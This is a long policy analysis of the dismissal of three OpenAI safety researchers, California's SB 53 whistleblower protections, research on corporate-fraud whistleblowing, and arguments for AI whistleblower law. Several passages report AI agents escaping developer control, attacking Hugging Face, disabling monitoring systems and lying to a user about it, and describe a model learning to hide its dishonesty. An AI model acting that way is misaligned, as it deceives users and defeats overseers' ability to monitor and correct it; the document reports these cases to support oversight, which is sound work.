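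In the joint letter, the researchers maintain that their conduct served OpenAI's mission and was normal practice at the company when it happened. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being the source of The Information's article and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. METR, which has since hired him, declined to comment on the dismissals.

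### OpenAI's account

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote in a reply on 9 October, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". They declined to describe the breach because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and they did not think a public exchange would resolve anything.

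OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the sole reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang having access to the inbox. Its objection was presumably to how Wang used that access, but OpenAI has not given details.

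OpenAI says it did not fire anyone for raising concerns, and the research leaders wrote that they would stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They agreed with the letter that the industry must preserve the ability to monitor frontier models, and said they had "championed" the three researchers' voices.

The researchers' public statements offer some support for this. While at OpenAI, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI evidently tolerated such opinions, at least for a time.

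OpenAI also had good reason to keep its architectures from rivals. Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" in October but told its employees not to share model architectures with them, because the risk of leaks was too high. Disappearing messages hinder leak investigations, even if nobody meant to hide anything, because they destroy evidence that could have cleared the sender.

### Agreed, disputed and unknown

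Both sides agree that OpenAI fired all three researchers after investigating how they handled information, and that Korbak was supposed to talk to METR. OpenAI has not denied checking the researchers' phones. The two accounts overlap more than the public argument suggests, because Korbak and Balesni themselves say the company complained about their contact with outsiders.

They disagree on whether that contact broke OpenAI's rules or revealed any secrets, and whether the researchers' safety advocacy contributed to the decision. OpenAI also calls its policies clear, while the letter describes "shifting lines". Both may be right, because a company can have a clear policy against discussing architectures with outsiders while its staff routinely discuss related matters with them.

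The public does not know what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, or who received it. Nolan, citing Bloomberg, writes that at least some of the information at the centre of the investigation was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Nor does the public know what the further breach of trust was, whether the researchers know what it was, or whether OpenAI found The Information's source.

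Many former employees and outside commentators sided with the researchers, partly because OpenAI had faced a similar accusation from Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. That history is a reason to want evidence from OpenAI, but it does not show what these three people did. The blog Astral Codex Ten went further and wrote that the accusations against the researchers "now seem to be false", which the public record does not establish. The researchers have denied the accusations consistently and in detail, and OpenAI has withheld the facts needed to test its account.

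### Would SB 53 protect them?

No retaliation claim by any of the three has become public. No court has ruled on the dismissals, so any application of SB 53 to them is only analysis. The researchers still have time to file an administrative complaint with California's Labor Commissioner, since employees generally have a year to do so.

Only covered employees, in effect staff with safety duties, can use the act to report a danger. Korbak and Balesni probably qualified, because both helped to investigate agents that had escaped their developer's control and both worked on ways to catch models that hide what they are doing. The Hugging Face break-in may not have been a critical safety incident, because there are no reports that it killed or injured anyone. Their status would be the same either way, because it depends on whether they were responsible for the risk of such incidents.

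It is less clear whether Wang was a covered employee. She worked on one of OpenAI's safety or alignment teams, but she is best known for a public campaign, and a court would look at her job duties instead. A notice of rights addressed to her as a covered employee would help her case.

The act protects only reports made to certain government offices or to people inside the company, so it did not protect reports to the outside evaluators METR, Redwood and Greenblatt. Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, does not cover reports to private outside groups either.

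Charlie Bullock of LawAI reached the same conclusion soon after the first reports, though he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. In a post that Nolan reprints, he said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that there probably should not be one.

He has a point about organisations that an employee picks herself, since they may have no duty to keep a company's secrets and no power to make it act. The argument is much weaker for an evaluator the company has invited in. An employee who answers METR's questions during an inquiry is doing what the company asked, yet under SB 53 the company could still fire her for answering too candidly. Legislators could fix this by protecting truthful answers to an evaluator within the agreed scope of its work. This would put few more secrets at risk, because the company would already have decided what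 the evaluator could see.

The researchers' best argument rests on the warnings they gave their superiors at OpenAI. Balesni raised the dangers of opaque architectures with a senior executive and in a channel that included the chief scientist. A court could well find that the executive, the chief scientist, or both had authority over him, though it is less certain that a board member would qualify. Korbak says he raised similar concerns for months.

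These warnings would also have to concern a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Loss of control over a model can create such a danger, but a proposal that all companies avoid a type of design is closer to a policy argument than to a report of a specific danger. Korbak and Balesni would have a stronger claim if they had warned that a particular OpenAI model was becoming hard to monitor and explained how it might escape control.

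OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems during tasks, and in one of them Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. If the researchers knew of similar behaviour when they gave their warnings, they could more easily show reasonable cause.

Some of their other activity would not count. The pacing letter and their posts on X were public statements. Korbak complained internally that METR needed more access, but that complaint alone described a weak investigation, not a danger. They wrote their letter to the board after OpenAI had fired them, so it cannot have caused the dismissals.

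A researcher who sued would first have to show that a protected warning more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. Korbak could point to the months of warnings, the lack of a written reason and OpenAI's dismissal of three prominent safety advocates together. OpenAI would reply that its investigation began with a press leak, not with the warnings, and that many other critics kept their jobs.

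If the researcher met that burden, OpenAI would have to prove its independent reasons by clear and convincing evidence. It would need to show the court what the researcher did, and probably how it had treated other employees who did the same, and could no longer rely on a general reference to a breach of trust. For example, if other staff used Signal with outside researchers and kept their jobs, OpenAI would struggle to justify dismissing Korbak for doing so. Wang's case would depend on different evidence, such as the inbox's access records and her request to have her access removed.

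The researchers could also be innocent of the leak and still lose a legal claim. According to Astral Codex Ten, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI was angry about the leak and dismissed a few people close to it to deter everyone else. That would be unjust, but at-will employment allows a company to dismiss someone over a mistaken suspicion. SB 53 would help only if the researchers' warnings contributed to the decision to dismiss them.

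### Politicians and California's lawsuit

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said on the day of the first report that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". He and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

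The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. Its signatories could not compel a reply because Democrats were in the minority. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, and its committees will be able to issue subpoenas.

The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers". That may turn out to be fair in the everyday sense of the word, but the researchers deny disclosing anything secret to outsiders. They say OpenAI punished them for internal warnings and authorised conversations.

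The same letter may contain a clearer example. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had gone to executives months before the Hugging Face break-in, worried that nobody was watching the newest models closely enough during tests. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule.

In November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. He brought claims for public nuisance and under the state's unfair competition law, which bans unfair or fraudulent business practices, but none for retaliation against employees. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot" and says it is strengthening its safeguards. The court has not yet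 decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

The lawsuit could still matter to whistleblowers. If OpenAI's testing was unlawful, section 1102.5 may protect employees who warned managers about it, including those outside the safety team. Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, and both California statutes recognise his office as a channel for employee reports.

### Resigning or organising instead

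Employees who doubt that whistleblower law will protect them have other options, and these protect different things.

| Route | What the law protects | What the employee still risks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning executives or the Attorney General | Under SB 53, a covered employee's report of a catastrophic danger | Having to prove that the report contributed to her dismissal |
| Talking to an outside evaluator | Nothing specific, even if the company invited the evaluator | Dismissal, and a lawsuit if she reveals secrets |
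| Resigning and warning the public | Nothing specific to whistleblowers | Her salary, and a lawsuit if she reveals secrets |
| Organising with colleagues | Joint action over working conditions | Dismissal for a strike over other issues |

METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in alarmed Jacob Coxon, and within days he resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) calls him a whistleblower and reports that he has since repeated his warning in testimony.

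Unlike Korbak, Coxon did not have to prove why he had lost his job, and Anthropic could no longer threaten to fire him. He could speak freely because he was giving his opinion on a danger that companies openly discuss. But his route has a drawback for safety, because someone who leaves can no longer object to a launch or see the next model's results. Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Coxon later pledged to donate his equity, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as self-interested.

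Astral Codex Ten argues for staying and organising. The National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions, protects "concerted activity", in which two or more workers act together over their working conditions, even if they have not won a union election. A company may not fire workers for belonging to such a group, planning demands together or striking over workplace conditions, although it may be able to replace strikers. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already helps interested employees.

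The blog argues that many safety questions are also workplace questions, including whistleblower protections, audits and the size of safety teams. Even the fear that AI will soon improve itself without human help is partly a workplace concern, since such systems would replace AI researchers. A strike over a purely political or technical demand would not have the same protection, but the blog argues that a company would hesitate to fire a dozen top researchers even if the law allowed it, because they are so hard to replace.

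That may be true of a dozen people acting together, but OpenAI was willing to dismiss three well-known researchers at once. The most sought-after staff also have most of the leverage, while a junior evaluator may know just as much about a dangerous model. The blog's most ambitious idea is for employee groups at rival companies to jointly refuse to build models that are hard to monitor. It concedes that this might be on the border of legality.

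The National Labor Relations Act might have protected Wang, Korbak and Balesni if OpenAI had fired them for jointly demanding better rules on working with auditors, because such rules govern how staff do their jobs. It probably would not have covered a campaign about model architectures. The act also excludes supervisors, so a researcher who manages others might have no protection under it.

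## Whether protection makes insiders speak: evidence from corporate fraud

Too few AI employees have reported dangers for anyone to measure whether laws like SB 53 make them more willing to speak up. Researchers have much better data on corporate fraud. They have found that employees reveal a substantial share of it and that rewards increase reporting, but there is little evidence that protection from dismissal alone does.

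A whistleblower law can ban retaliation, which reduces what an employee stands to lose by reporting. It can also offer a reward, which gives her something to gain, or provide a well-known channel, which makes reporting easier. Many laws do more than one of these. Research by Heemin Lee of Baruch College, described by Chicago Booth, found that the SEC's whistleblower programme and state laws that pay rewards can help deter fraud. But the SEC programme introduced rewards, stronger protection and a direct channel together, so we cannot tell from its success which of them mattered.

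### Who reveals fraud

In the best-known study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, removed the weak ones, and searched about 800 news articles per case to work out who first exposed each fraud.

Employees exposed the fraud in 17% of cases, compared with 13% each for the media and industry regulators, 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. The researchers counted only whoever started the scandal, so for Enron they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the famous whistleblower. Some journalists may have had secret sources inside the company, so the true share for employees could be higher.

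The sample contains only frauds that came to light, and nobody knows how many employees kept quiet about the others. But Dyck and colleagues doubt that many frauds can happen without several employees knowing. Of the 27 employee whistleblowers they studied closely, 37% concealed their identity. Among those whose identities became known, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or seen their responsibilities significantly changed.

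The same study contains the most direct test of legal protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for employees who report fraud took effect in 2002, partway through the period studied. Auditors, who also had new duties, went from revealing 6% of frauds to 24%. The researchers found no evidence that the protection for employees had any effect.

That result is a reason to doubt that a ban on retaliation is enough, but it is not strong evidence that protection is useless. With 27 employee cases split between the two periods, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and the data end about two years after the act passed.

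### What happens after a report

Jaron Wilde studied whether reports do any good once someone makes them, using complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles retaliation complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley. According to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, he identified 317 public companies whose employees had filed such complaints between 2003 and 2010. In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, Wilde found that these companies then misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively, compared with similar firms. The effect lasted at least two years beyond the year of the complaint.

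Wilde's explanation, in Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, is that managers take a complaint as a warning that regulators may look at them more closely. This is plausible because OSHA must pass the allegations to the SEC. But employees may be most likely to complain when misconduct is at its worst, and then some of the improvement would have happened anyway. The comparison with other firms reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

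Whistleblower reports also seem to help regulators punish fraud. Call, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, studied SEC and Justice Department cases. Their data covered 1,133 firms between 1978 and 2012, 145 of which had at least one whistleblower, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck. Compliance Week reports that they found whistleblower involvement raised penalties by 30% and nearly doubled prison sentences.

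The evidence is less clear on whether whistleblowers save regulators time. JD Supra's *Study Finds Whistleblowers Increase Penalties* reports that in the working paper, whistleblowers prolonged investigation and enforcement by ten months on average. In the published version, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, regulators began proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved. Both could be true, since a case can start earlier and still take longer. The larger weakness is that Call and colleagues looked only at allegations that led to enforcement. Insiders may also be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would attract heavy penalties even without a whistleblower.

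Neither Wilde nor Call and colleagues tested whether protection makes people speak. They studied what happens when somebody already has.

### What money adds

Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows of fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf, in what is called a qui tam lawsuit, and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. These lawsuits are common in healthcare because the government pays for so much of it. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. The gap remained after they controlled for regulation and how hierarchical companies were, although healthcare may differ from other industries in ways they did not measure.

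A later study, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), dealt with that problem by comparing courts. It analysed more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. Three appeals-court decisions in that period made such lawsuits more lucrative, but only in the districts each court covered, so the researchers could compare changes in those districts with changes elsewhere over the same years. The decisions came close to a natural experiment because the courts assign judges to cases at random.

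Where the potential rewards rose, employees and others filed 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, which the researchers took as a sign that the information was more valuable. Higher rewards did not make people less likely to report internally first.

Dey and colleagues also tracked up to 1,168 whistleblowers after they sued. In the long term, their annual income was about $6,500 lower than comparable colleagues', but their expected reward was about $140,000, which on average more than covered the loss. The income figures are rough because they are based on the median income of each person's neighbourhood, and the averages don't show the people who lost their careers and won nothing.

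The law banned retaliation against these whistleblowers, but only 21% of the employees' cases involved none. More than a third said their employer had fired them. The ban gave them grounds to sue afterwards but often failed to prevent retaliation.

A whistleblower's reward from the SEC depends on how actively the agency enforces the law. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of what it collects, and only when it wins sanctions of more than $1 million. It awarded about $600 million in 2023 and about $60 million in 2025. In the 2026 fiscal year, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*, it received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people. It brought 348 enforcement actions that year, less than half as many as in 2023. An employee who reports today cannot know how active the agency will be when her case is ready.

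The number of tips is a poor measure of success. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) attributes about 12,000 of that year's 27,000 tips to two people. The same two also inflated the totals for 2023 and 2024, and without them the number was roughly flat from 2022 to 2024, according to Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*.

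### What a channel adds

An employee can use a reporting channel only if she knows about it. In *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) studied OSHA's press releases about workplace safety violations. OSHA used a cutoff to decide which violations to announce, so the researchers could compare otherwise similar cases with and without a press release. After a release, whistleblower tips from nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15%.

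The increase was larger when OSHA's press release mentioned its whistleblower programme or described misconduct that whistleblowers had reported, which suggests that awareness of the channel mattered. But a press release also shows employees that the agency acts on violations, and the study cannot fully separate the two effects.

Evidence on companies' own hotlines is weaker. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more active systems faced fewer lawsuits, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. "Active" meant that more employees reported, gave more detail and got more follow-up from managers.

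A busy hotline may therefore be a sign of a healthy company rather than of widespread misconduct. But the correlations Welch described in Security Magazine don't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because good managers probably both encourage reports and avoid getting sued. The data also came from NAVEX, which sells hotlines.

Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested companies' hotlines more directly, by contacting them himself with inquiries about possible misconduct. Some had faults that would have hindered a real report. Such tests would suit AI companies well because they do not require waiting for a scandal or trusting a written policy.

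NAVEX's *2025 Whistleblowing and Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025) covers 2.15 million reports made in 2024 at organisations with nearly 70 million employees in total, or about three reports per 100 employees. At that rate, an AI company with 5,000 staff would receive about 150 reports a year. This rate is somewhat too high as a general benchmark because it excludes organisations with fewer than ten reports. Still, a company of that size that receives only two or three reports a year should ask whether its staff trust the hotline.

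### Which effect has the strongest evidence

| | Best test | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from dismissal | Dyck and colleagues, before and after Sarbanes-Oxley | No detectable effect | Few employee cases, and only about two years under the act |
| Payment | Dey and colleagues, court decisions that raised rewards | 6.9% more lawsuits | Covers only fraud against the government |
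| A well-known channel | Heese and Leonelli, OSHA press releases | About 15% more tips | Releases also show that the agency acts |

The evidence is strongest for paying whistleblowers, because the court decisions came close to a natural experiment and the healthcare comparison supports the same conclusion. The evidence for publicizing a reporting channel ranks second. The percentage for publicity is larger, but the two figures measure responses to quite different changes, so they do not show that publicity works better than money.

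Legislators should not conclude from these studies that money or publicity can replace protection. The False Claims Act and the workplace safety law both already forbade retaliation, so neither study shows what would happen without that ban.

### False and malicious reports

Companies worry that employees will abuse whistleblower laws, and Mondaq's *New Whistleblower Rules Encourage a Nation of Paid Informants* asks whether payment distorts what people report. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) found that only 30% of False Claims Act lawsuits ended in a settlement, which it said raised concern about meritless allegations.

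However, a lawsuit may fail to settle because the evidence is too weak to prove a true claim. A better test is whether the quality of lawsuits falls when rewards rise. The 2021 study found that the share of lawsuits that settled rose by about 3%. Dyck and colleagues likewise found that a smaller share of shareholder suits were frivolous in healthcare, where rewards are common, than in other industries.

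In the SEC's experience, a more practical problem is that two people can send thousands of tips, which somebody has to sort through. The agency barred five people from its award programme in 2025 after repeated frivolous claims. Lawyers cited in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) said AI is now leading to a surge of tips, though they thought some might become "compelling" cases.

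Malicious reports are harder to measure. An employee who expects to lose her job might make a report so that her dismissal looks like retaliation. Dyck and colleagues found wrongful-dismissal lawsuits in 29% of the cases with a named employee, but could not tell whether the employee was fired for reporting or reported in revenge for being fired. Laws usually deal with this by letting the employer prove that it would have dismissed her anyway, as California does. Some employees surely abuse the protections, but these studies give no reason to think that abuse is common enough to outweigh the benefit of the frauds employees expose.

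### What carries over to frontier AI

The finding that applies best to AI companies is that employees know things outsiders do not. An accountant can find fraud in a company's books, but an outsider may have no way to learn that managers skipped a safety test. If AI staff are willing to speak, they should therefore account for at least as large a share of serious disclosures as employees do in fraud cases.

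AI employees have more to lose, though. An expected reward of $140,000 is about three years' salary for an ordinary employee, according to Dey and colleagues, but only 7% of the $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. More than a third of the employees in the fraud study hid their names, and staying anonymous would be harder on a small AI safety team. But rival AI companies compete hard for good researchers, so a researcher who blows the whistle may find another job more easily than an accountant who does.

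Rewards are the hardest part of fraud programmes to copy. These programmes pay a share of the penalty, so an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law would get nothing. Even a 30% share of SB 53's largest fine, $1 million, would be $300,000, and that fine would not qualify for an award under the SEC's threshold. European fines are large enough to fund large rewards, since a tenth of a $600 million fine would be $60 million, but the EU's directive does not require member states to pay them.

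A government could instead pay for warnings about dangers that break no law, but someone would have to decide which warnings deserved money. In a fraud case, that decision can eventually rest on a court ruling or a settlement. Experts may disagree for years about whether a model is dangerous, and if no disaster happens, the employee may have been wrong or her warning may have worked. Paying for alarming predictions would also encourage people to exaggerate them. The fraud studies judge reports by settlements and penalties, so they provide little evidence that such exaggeration would not be a problem.

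Compensating a whistleblower for her losses would be safer than offering her a reward, because she could not come out ahead and so would have little reason to invent a danger. A public fund could cover lost salary and perhaps some lost equity for an employee whose report met the legal standard, whether or not the feared harm occurred. No study cited here has tested such a fund. It would also have to pay quickly. In two of the reward cases that Dyck and colleagues describe, the money took five and ten years to arrive.

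Publicity is cheaper and could start at once. California's Attorney General could announce cases in which an insider's report led him to act, without naming the person, and include the address of his hotline. If AI staff respond as other workers did, these announcements would bring in more reports from neighbouring companies than a notice on the office wall would. The OSHA study is the closest to AI because it concerns danger rather than money, but it differs in that OSHA can send an inspector to check a machine against a written rule.

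## Why those who expect concealment and those who want routine oversight both ask for it

In October 2024, about two weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball proposed legal protection for AI whistleblowers in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had supported the bill, while Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center think tank, had been one of its best-known critics. They still disagreed about the bill and about how dangerous AI is likely to be, so their article helps show why an alignment pessimist and a moderate would want the same law.

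### What Ball and Kokotajlo proposed

Both men thought the public could not debate AI policy sensibly, because a few companies did most of the leading research and rarely published it. Legislators who did not know what the companies were building might pass bad laws or fail to act when they should. A company might even build a system powerful enough to change the world while only its staff, and perhaps top American officials, knew about it.

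They suggested four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment. A company would announce when a model first reached a major new capability, without explaining how. It would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow. It would also publish its safety cases, the arguments for why its models will not cause a catastrophe, with secrets removed and no need for a regulator to approve them. Employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks would have legal protection. The starting point for this would be the final text of SB 1047, whose whistleblower protections the article called "reasonably close to the ideal."

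A dishonest company could appear to comply with the first three measures by publishing false statements. Ball addressed this in a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. He said the plan relied on whistleblowers for enforcement because it had no government audits or investigations. If a company published a safety plan and then ignored it, an employee could tell the government and back up the claim. Kokotajlo gave an example from OpenAI, which he said had broken its own approval procedure when GPT-4 was released in India and had told nobody, though he thought the release had hurt no one. Microsoft denied the breach in June 2024 but soon confirmed that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the safety board's prior review.

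Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* places the two men in a growing coalition for transparency that also includes Yoshua Bengio.

### Why pessimists want it

Kokotajlo expects the first signs of danger to appear inside the companies. In one of his scenarios, a company is using an AI system to automate most of its research when it discovers that the system is sometimes dishonest. Stopping would let competitors get ahead, so the team penalises the dishonesty in training until it detects no more. The system may now be honest, or it may have learned to hide its dishonesty better. An outsider who sees only the finished model cannot see the warning signs, and the only people who saw them are a few company employees.

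He thinks people tend to rationalise whatever their incentives favour, so a company struggling to beat its competitors will take too much risk and sincerely underestimate it. He applies this to the whole industry and does not assume that executives lie. If he is right, a company can conceal a danger without anyone deciding to, because managers who have convinced themselves that a problem is minor see nothing to disclose.

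*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues more bluntly that under voluntary self-policing, a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". Its main evidence is that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. That example is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's technical report indicates that the company worked out its agents' role on 20 July, four days after the announcement. A stronger example is another incident, which OpenAI kept quiet about for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman said of such delays that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked". Slow disclosure does not prove that OpenAI meant to hide the incidents, but an employee free to report could have shortened either delay.

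Some pessimists want governments to halt dangerous AI development altogether, and they would need insiders too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous research. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a coalition body would track chips, and anyone training a model above a set size would have to report the code, data and computing power involved. Inspectors can count chips, but they would find it much harder to spot a banned research project that needs few of them, while a colleague on the project would know about it.

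An earlier treaty proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), addresses this explicitly in Article 8, which covers communicating dangers and protecting whistleblowers. Such a treaty would require more of whistleblowers than SB 53 does, because some would have to report their own government's project to foreigners. They could then face espionage charges, against which a ban on dismissal would offer little protection.

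### Why moderates want it

Ball told the podcast that OpenAI and its competitors seemed to him "pretty responsible actors". He suspected that companies could keep AI under control by fixing problems as they arose, as engineers do elsewhere. But he did not think his hunch should settle public policy. Even well-meaning executives have an incentive to assume this approach will work, and he was not certain it would. A moderate can therefore think well of a company and still want someone to check its claims.

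He also doubted that anyone could write good rules for the next few years of AI, and preferred laws that give people better information. Whistleblower protection fits this preference because it does not dictate a company's choice of design. Kokotajlo described a choice a company might face between a system whose reasoning people can read and one that performs equally well with a third of the computing power. A law requiring the readable system would commit the industry to one technique, which might be the wrong one. A whistleblower law would leave the decision to the company but let a worried employee tell an official about it. In 2026, OpenAI's staff were arguing over designs of roughly this kind.

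*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues more generally that frontier AI law should apply to large developers, not to particular models or uses. Ball had joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy by the time the paper was published.

The experts whom Newsom convened after his veto were also open to protecting reports of conduct that breaks no law (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). Newsom had rejected a bill full of technical duties, but the advice he then asked for still included whistleblower protection.

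Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* gives a company's version of the moderate case. It acknowledges that people disagree about whether and when AI could be catastrophic, and says that publishing safety practices would help policymakers decide whether they need to regulate further. Its proposed framework would require each company to describe how employees can raise concerns about the company's safety plan and how it protects them from retaliation. This requirement is modest, since a company could meet it by accurately describing a poor process. But Anthropic later supported SB 53, which creates rights that employees can enforce.

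SB 53 is an example of such a check on published plans. As LawAI points out, it gave legal protection for the first time to employees who correct a company's public statements about its safety framework, though only if they do so by telling the authorities.

### What an insider's silence is worth

Pessimists want whistleblower protection mostly so that they will hear warnings, while moderates can also value it for what they learn when nobody gives one. A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why.

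Suppose an outsider wonders whether a company is hiding a dangerous result. If there is a danger, insiders will report it with probability *s*. If there is none, they will never raise a false alarm. Silence is then certain when the company is safe, and has probability 1 − *s* when it is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

odds of danger after silence = odds of danger before × (1 − *s*)

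Suppose *s* is 0.6, as it might be if employees felt well protected. A pessimist who puts the chance of a hidden danger at 50% starts with odds of 1 to 1, and silence reduces them to 0.4 to 1, or a probability of about 29%. A moderate who starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, ends at about 2%.

If employees are so afraid to speak that *s* is only 0.05, their silence lowers the pessimist's estimate only from 50% to about 49%. This small change is reasonable, and public reassurances from the company would not alter the calculation.

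Each side can also expect the law to help persuade the other. At *s* = 0.6, the moderate thinks there is a 97% chance that nobody will report, in which case the pessimist should become much less worried. The pessimist thinks there is a 30% chance of a report. Because this version has no false alarms, a report would prove the danger, and the moderate would have to accept it. Safe companies have the same reason as moderates to support protection, since it makes their employees' silence some evidence of safety.

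### How false alarms and blind spots weaken the result

Employees sometimes raise false alarms. Let *f* be the probability that someone reports a danger when there is none. Silence then multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), and a report multiplies them by *s*/*f*.

| Chance of a report if there is a danger | Chance of a false alarm if there is none | After silence: 50% and 5% become | After a report: 50% and 5% become |
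|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 49% and 4.8% | 100% and 100% |
| 60% | 0% | 29% and 2.1% | 100% and 100% |
| 60% | 20% | 33% and 2.6% | 75% and 14% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% and 5% | 50% and 5% |

False alarms in the third row barely change what can be inferred from silence, but they make a report much weaker evidence. A moderate who hears one would still think there was an 86% chance that the company had nothing to hide. Someone competent would therefore need to investigate reports, and moderates have good reason to prefer a "reasonable cause" standard to one that requires only good faith. In the last row, employees are as likely to complain about a safe company as a dangerous one, so neither a report nor silence helps anyone tell which kind it is.

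Employees may also fail to see the danger. If staff cannot see half of all dangers, they can report at most half, so their silence can at best lower a 50% suspicion of danger to 33%. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, thinks this kind of failure is the most likely. He expects the first AI catastrophe to happen because someone miscalculated the risk or did not believe in it, rather than because someone knew and chose to ignore it. He also doubts that people who have worked hard to build something and make it safe can think critically about its risks. Whistleblower protection does nothing about an error that everyone at the company shares, though outside evaluators might catch it.

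The chance that someone reports a danger also depends on how many people know about it. If ten employees know and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. If the company restricts the information to two people, the chance falls to about 10%. Ball thought AI companies were already dividing up information in this way, partly for security, and expected it to continue. Assuming independence also overstates these chances, because colleagues share managers, friends and fears, so whatever silences one of them will often silence the rest.

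In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi notes that interviews about extinction risk tend to feature former employees of AI companies. He says that current employees hold back mainly because of cultural pressure, though some also lack permission. Those interviews were about personal opinions, and an employee who avoids them might still report a specific danger. But a law against retaliation can do little about an employee's wish to stay on good terms with colleagues.

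A lack of reports is informative only to people who would have heard about any that were made. Reports under SB 53 go to officials or managers, and the public has no right to see them. Until the Attorney General's office starts publishing annual summaries in 2027, voters cannot tell whether it has received no reports or fifty, so a lack of reports mainly reassures that office.

The two camps may also disagree about *s*. A moderate who trusts the law might use 0.6, while a pessimist who thinks companies will still find ways to punish people might use 0.05. They would then draw different conclusions from the same silence, which would hardly change the pessimist's mind. The fraud studies do not settle who is right, because they found little evidence that banning retaliation is enough to make employees speak.

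### Where they disagree

On the podcast, Ball said that whistleblower law should not protect people who publish a company's intellectual property, and Kokotajlo agreed. Kokotajlo had earlier signed the Right to Warn letter, which called for letting employees publish confidential information as a last resort. The two positions don't necessarily conflict, because the letter called for this mainly where employees had no adequate confidential channel, and he and Ball were discussing how to create one.

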